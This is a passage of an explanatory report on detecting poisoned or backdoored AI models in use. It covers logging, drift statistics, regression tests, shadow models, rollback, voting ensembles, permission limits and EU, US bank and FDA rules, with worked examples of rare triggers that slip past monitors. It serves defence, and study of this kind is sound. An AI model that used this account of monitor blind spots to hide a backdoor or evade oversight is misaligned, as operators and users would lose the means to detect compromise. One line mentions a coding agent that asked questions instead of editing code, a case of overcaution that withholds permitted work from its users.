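An operator can log every input and output, along with the model version and any action that followed. Logging doesn't detect tampering by itself, but it helps the operator investigate complaints. If a teacher reports that the school chatbot called Sydney the capital of Australia, the operator can look up the question, search for other wrong capitals and notice that the questions that led to them all mention an old atlas. The operator can then block questions that mention the atlas.

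An investigator can also use the log to look for the source of an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack detected in use back to the malicious training examples.

Logging poses a serious privacy risk. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a thief or a curious employee could read all of this in a full log. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, says organisations should generally protect an AI system's outputs as strictly as its inputs. It also suggests replacing personal details in training data with realistic substitutes, but doing the same to a log could destroy evidence. In the experiment where a model answered in German whenever a question mentioned Michael, replacing every name in the log would have hidden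 the trigger.

Deleting logs after 30 days protects users, but if a backdoor is discovered after three months, nobody can investigate its early use. One way to balance these needs is to keep the full text briefly and a bare record of actions, such as the addresses an agent contacted, for much longer.

### Drift statistics

Lenders often measure drift with the population stability index. An analyst sorts cases into groups, finds each group's share of the total in an old and a new period, and adds up this quantity over the groups:

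(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the lender used to approve 70 per cent of applications and now approves 60 per cent:

- approved: (0.60 − 0.70) × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70) = 0.015
- rejected: (0.40 − 0.30) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.029

The index is 0.044. By a common convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. A lender that followed this convention would therefore ignore the loss of 100,000 approvals per million applications, even though a loss that large would almost never happen by chance.

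Now suppose Snoogle, the dishonest supplier, sells 20 doctored applications that the model should have rejected. The table compares several changes from 700,000 approvals in a million:

| Change in approvals | New approval rate | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 fewer | 60% | 0.044 |
| 132,000 more | 83.2% | 0.10 |
| 458 more, a typical chance variation | 70.05% | 0.000001 |
| 20 more, all fraudulent | 70.002% | 0.000000002 |

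A stricter threshold would not help, because chance alone produces an index about 500 times as large as the fraud does. Drift statistics can catch broad manipulation, such as an attack that makes a spam filter reject most legitimate mail, but they miss a rarely used backdoor.

Waiting to see who repays doesn't solve the problem either. If 5 per cent of the 700,000 approved borrowers normally default, the lender expects about 35,000 defaults, give or take 180, so an extra 20 defaults would not stand out.

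A narrower statistic can do better if the analyst knows what to count. Suppose about 10 applications in a million normally request an odd amount such as 20,013, and this month 30 do. The index barely moves because it gives little weight to rare groups. But 30 is more than six standard deviations above the expected 10, so a simple count would raise an alarm. Choosing the feature in advance is hard. An analyst who counts thousands of features will get some alarms by chance, and Snoogle can pick a change that nobody is counting.

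The index also depends on which old period is used. If the approval rate falls by one percentage point a month for ten months, comparing each month with the one before gives an index below 0.0005, while comparing the last month with the first gives 0.044. A slow change can be missed if the old period keeps moving forward, which is why the upload detector also needed a fixed reference.

When an alarm goes off, the speed of the change is only a weak clue to whether the cause is an attack. The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. That makes sense for an attacker in a hurry, but a patient one can change a detector in small steps. Harmless changes can also be abrupt. The NSA's examples of drift include a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial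 Intelligence Act* (2025) mentions a hospital's new X-ray machine, which can change how every image looks.

### Testing and releasing updates

Before releasing an update, an operator can rerun a fixed set of tests and compare the results with the previous version's. Programmers call this regression testing because it looks for abilities that have regressed. The NSA considers it necessary to check a model again whenever it incorporates new data or user feedback.

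Individual answers can be more informative than the total score. Suppose the school chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly before an update and 899 afterwards. The score has barely changed, but 12 answers could have gone from right to wrong while 11 went from wrong to right. If nine of the 12 errors concern African capitals, someone may have poisoned the data.

A fixed test set works well for this kind of sabotage, which needs no trigger. It can't reveal the atlas backdoor unless a question contains the trigger phrase. An operator who discovers a trigger can add it to the tests and check that later updates don't bring the backdoor back. The tests should stay out of the training data, or a model may do well on them because it was trained on the answers. They also have to measure the right things, unlike the tests that OpenAI ran on the flattering GPT-4o.

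An operator can also run a frozen earlier version of the model on the same live inputs as the new one. The big advantage over a fixed test set is that live inputs include the trigger whenever an attacker uses it. If the backdoor entered the model after the operator froze the old version, the two versions should disagree on those inputs.

Picking out the important disagreements is the hard part. If a legitimate update changes 1 per cent of the lender's decisions, the two versions disagree on about 10,000 applications in a million, and 20 of those might be fraudulent. Reviewing all 10,000 for five minutes each would take 833 hours. The lender could start with applications that the old version scored very low and the new one scored very high. If legitimate retraining produced only 100 of these, and all 20 fraudulent applications were also in this group, one in six of the group would be fraudulent.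 Chatbot versions are messier to compare, because two legitimate versions will often word the same answer differently.

Running two versions also roughly doubles the computation. Checking a random 1 per cent of applications takes much less, but has only an 18 per cent chance of including any of the 20 doctored ones. If the backdoor was already in the frozen version, both versions will produce the payload, however many inputs the operator checks.

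In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users, watches for trouble and then releases it more widely. This limits the damage from faults that show up quickly, but it does little to expose a backdoor with a rare trigger, since an attacker can wait until everyone has the update.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version of the model, is one of the few remedies that work before anyone understands what went wrong, as OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update showed. But the earlier version has to predate the compromise. If an operator keeps only the last four weekly versions and discovers a backdoor after ten weeks, all four may contain it. The operator must also remove the poisoned data before training again and roll back any stored notes that an agent wrote while compromised. Rollback can't recover losses such as money a lender has already paid out because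 of the compromised model.

### A second model

A second model built independently can reveal a backdoor that every version of the first one shares. The lender could buy another credit model from an unrelated supplier and have a loan officer review any application that the first model approves but the second rejects. Snoogle's doctored application should have no special effect on a model that Snoogle has never tampered with.

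The models have to be built independently, because two chatbots from different companies may share a base model or have training data containing the same planted documents. A model that looks for attacks can also be attacked. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector that learns from poisoned training data to ignore traffic containing a hidden trigger.

The NSA recommends combining several models by vote because poisoned data may affect only some of them. Under certain conditions, this protection can be proved. One method that Vassilev and colleagues describe divides the training data into separate groups and trains a model on each. Suppose the lender trains 51 models this way, assigning each record to a group based only on the record's contents. For a particular applicant, 38 models vote to reject and 13 to approve. Each planted record affects only one group, so 12 planted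 records can change at most 12 votes, which would still leave 26 votes to reject and 25 to approve. The attacker needs at least 13 planted records to get this applicant a loan.

This guarantee would not cover an attacker who plants 250 documents, since they could reach all 51 groups. But each group would contain only about five of them on average. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents were too few to plant a backdoor, so five might well have no effect. However, each model learns from only a fifty-first of the data, which would probably produce a rather poor chatbot.

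### Limits on what the model can do

An operator who limits a model's permissions may be able to block a payload without knowing that a backdoor exists. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that an attacker who controls a model's output can do less harm.

If the company's network allows connections only to approved addresses, it will block requests redirected by a backdoor like the one in Bulut's study, whatever the trigger was. The same rule would stop a coding agent from fetching a malicious program from an unknown site, a step that attackers could use in the Lazarus attack. The company has to apply the rule both where the model writes the code and where the code runs.

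The blocked request is also a much better warning than a drift statistic. If an agent makes a million requests and one goes to an address it has never contacted before, that address's share of earlier requests is zero, so calculating the stability index requires dividing by zero. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number such as 0.0001, and the index then stays below 0.001. A check on individual consequences raises an alarm at the first request to that address, because it tests whether the agent should contact it.

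Such checks work best when the operator can list what the system ought to do. A billing program may need only three addresses, but a general coding agent has good reasons to visit new sites. If 50 legitimate sessions a day trigger an alarm and each takes ten minutes to check, one employee will spend the whole day on them. Approving more addresses would reduce the false alarms, but each one gives an attacker another possible route. If the list includes a popular site for sharing code, a compromised agent could publish stolen data there without breaking the rule.

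Permission limits are also less useful when the harm is in the answer itself. The school chatbot can tell a pupil that Sydney is the capital of Australia without any network access. A coding agent can put a security flaw into a file it is allowed to edit, so another person or program has to review the code before it is used.

The lender can limit its losses simply by requiring a loan officer's approval for any loan above 10,000. Twenty fraudulent automatic approvals could then cost at most 200,000, compared with 5 million if the model could approve loans of 250,000 by itself. However, this rule slows service for honest borrowers and takes more staff time.

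### What official bodies ask for

Much of the official advice on monitoring concerns errors rather than attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the part of the EU's AI Act on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers banks' models. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the agency's approach to AI medical devices that change after approval.

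| Text | Deliberate compromise | Error and drift | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | Yes | No | Voluntary |
| NSA and partners | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| European Commission, Article 15 | Yes | Yes | Binding, but not yet in application |
| Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | Not mentioned | Yes | Not enforceable |
| FDA | Not its subject | Yes, for planned changes | Voluntary, though unplanned changes can require a new application |

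Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will shape its future inputs. The lender that stops collecting repayment records from one town has this problem. Article 15(5) covers attacks and calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The article leaves the choice of measures open, so the lender cannot tell from it whether a monthly stability index would be enough.

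One incident could fall under both paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* treats feedback loops as a cause of non-adversarial change, but an attacker could have started the lender's loop on purpose. Investigators would need to look for an attack as well as correct the data.

No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national arrangements were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does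 not change.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) replaces the version that American banks had used since 2011. It describes good practice as checking whether a model still performs as expected when customers or markets change, and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. It extends this to models from outside suppliers, even when a supplier won't share its code or data. A bank that followed this advice would probably notice if Snoogle's model had become inaccurate, but would be much less likely to notice 20 doctored applications.

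The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, another bank regulator, says that banks will face no supervisory criticism for not following the guidance. The guidance covers models such as a bank's logistic credit model but excludes generative AI and agents, and therefore the bank's chatbot. The regulators call these technologies novel and rapidly evolving, but plan to ask for information about banks' use of them.

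The FDA's change control plans have a different purpose, which is to let a manufacturer improve an approved device without applying again for every update. Each plan, which the FDA reviews in advance, describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. One of the FDA's examples, described in StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, is a patient monitor that its manufacturer may retrain to give fewer false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within set margins.

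Although the FDA wrote this guidance for planned improvements, such a plan could help expose tampering, serving the same purpose as the brief in Bulut's study. If a retrained patient monitor also began to ignore one kind of heart rhythm, an inspector could cite the plan to object. But a backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger could leave the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity within their margins.

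### What monitoring has caught

There is little evidence about how often monitoring catches a real compromise. Vassilev and colleagues list three poisoning cases outside the laboratory and say that all three systems kept learning from new data. One is the chatbot Tay, though it remains unclear whether Tay learned anything. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In the third, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to try to make the malware-scanning service VirusTotal misclassify it. None involved a backdoor activated by a rare trigger.

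Monitoring has caught some unwanted changes that no attacker caused, such as Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing code. These cases are evidence that operators can notice a broad change in behaviour, but they provide little evidence about hidden backdoors. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the known cases, because the number of compromises that went unnoticed is unknown.

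Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously. When real compromises are rare, most alarms are false, as in the imagined scan of public models. Frequent updates add more false alarms. If each release has a 5 per cent chance of failing a test by accident, a company that releases new weights every five hours will get about 1.7 false alarms a week from that test alone. An employee who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may dismiss the next one without reading it, so a sensitive monitor can catch fewer compromises than one that raises fewer, more reliable alarms.

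An organisation can partly measure how well its own monitoring works. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated "red team" to attack the organisation's systems as a test before deployment. The team could also plant harmless backdoors in a test copy of the model, mix their triggers into realistic traffic and count how often the monitoring staff notice. If the staff noticed three out of 20, the true detection rate for backdoors of that kind could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent.
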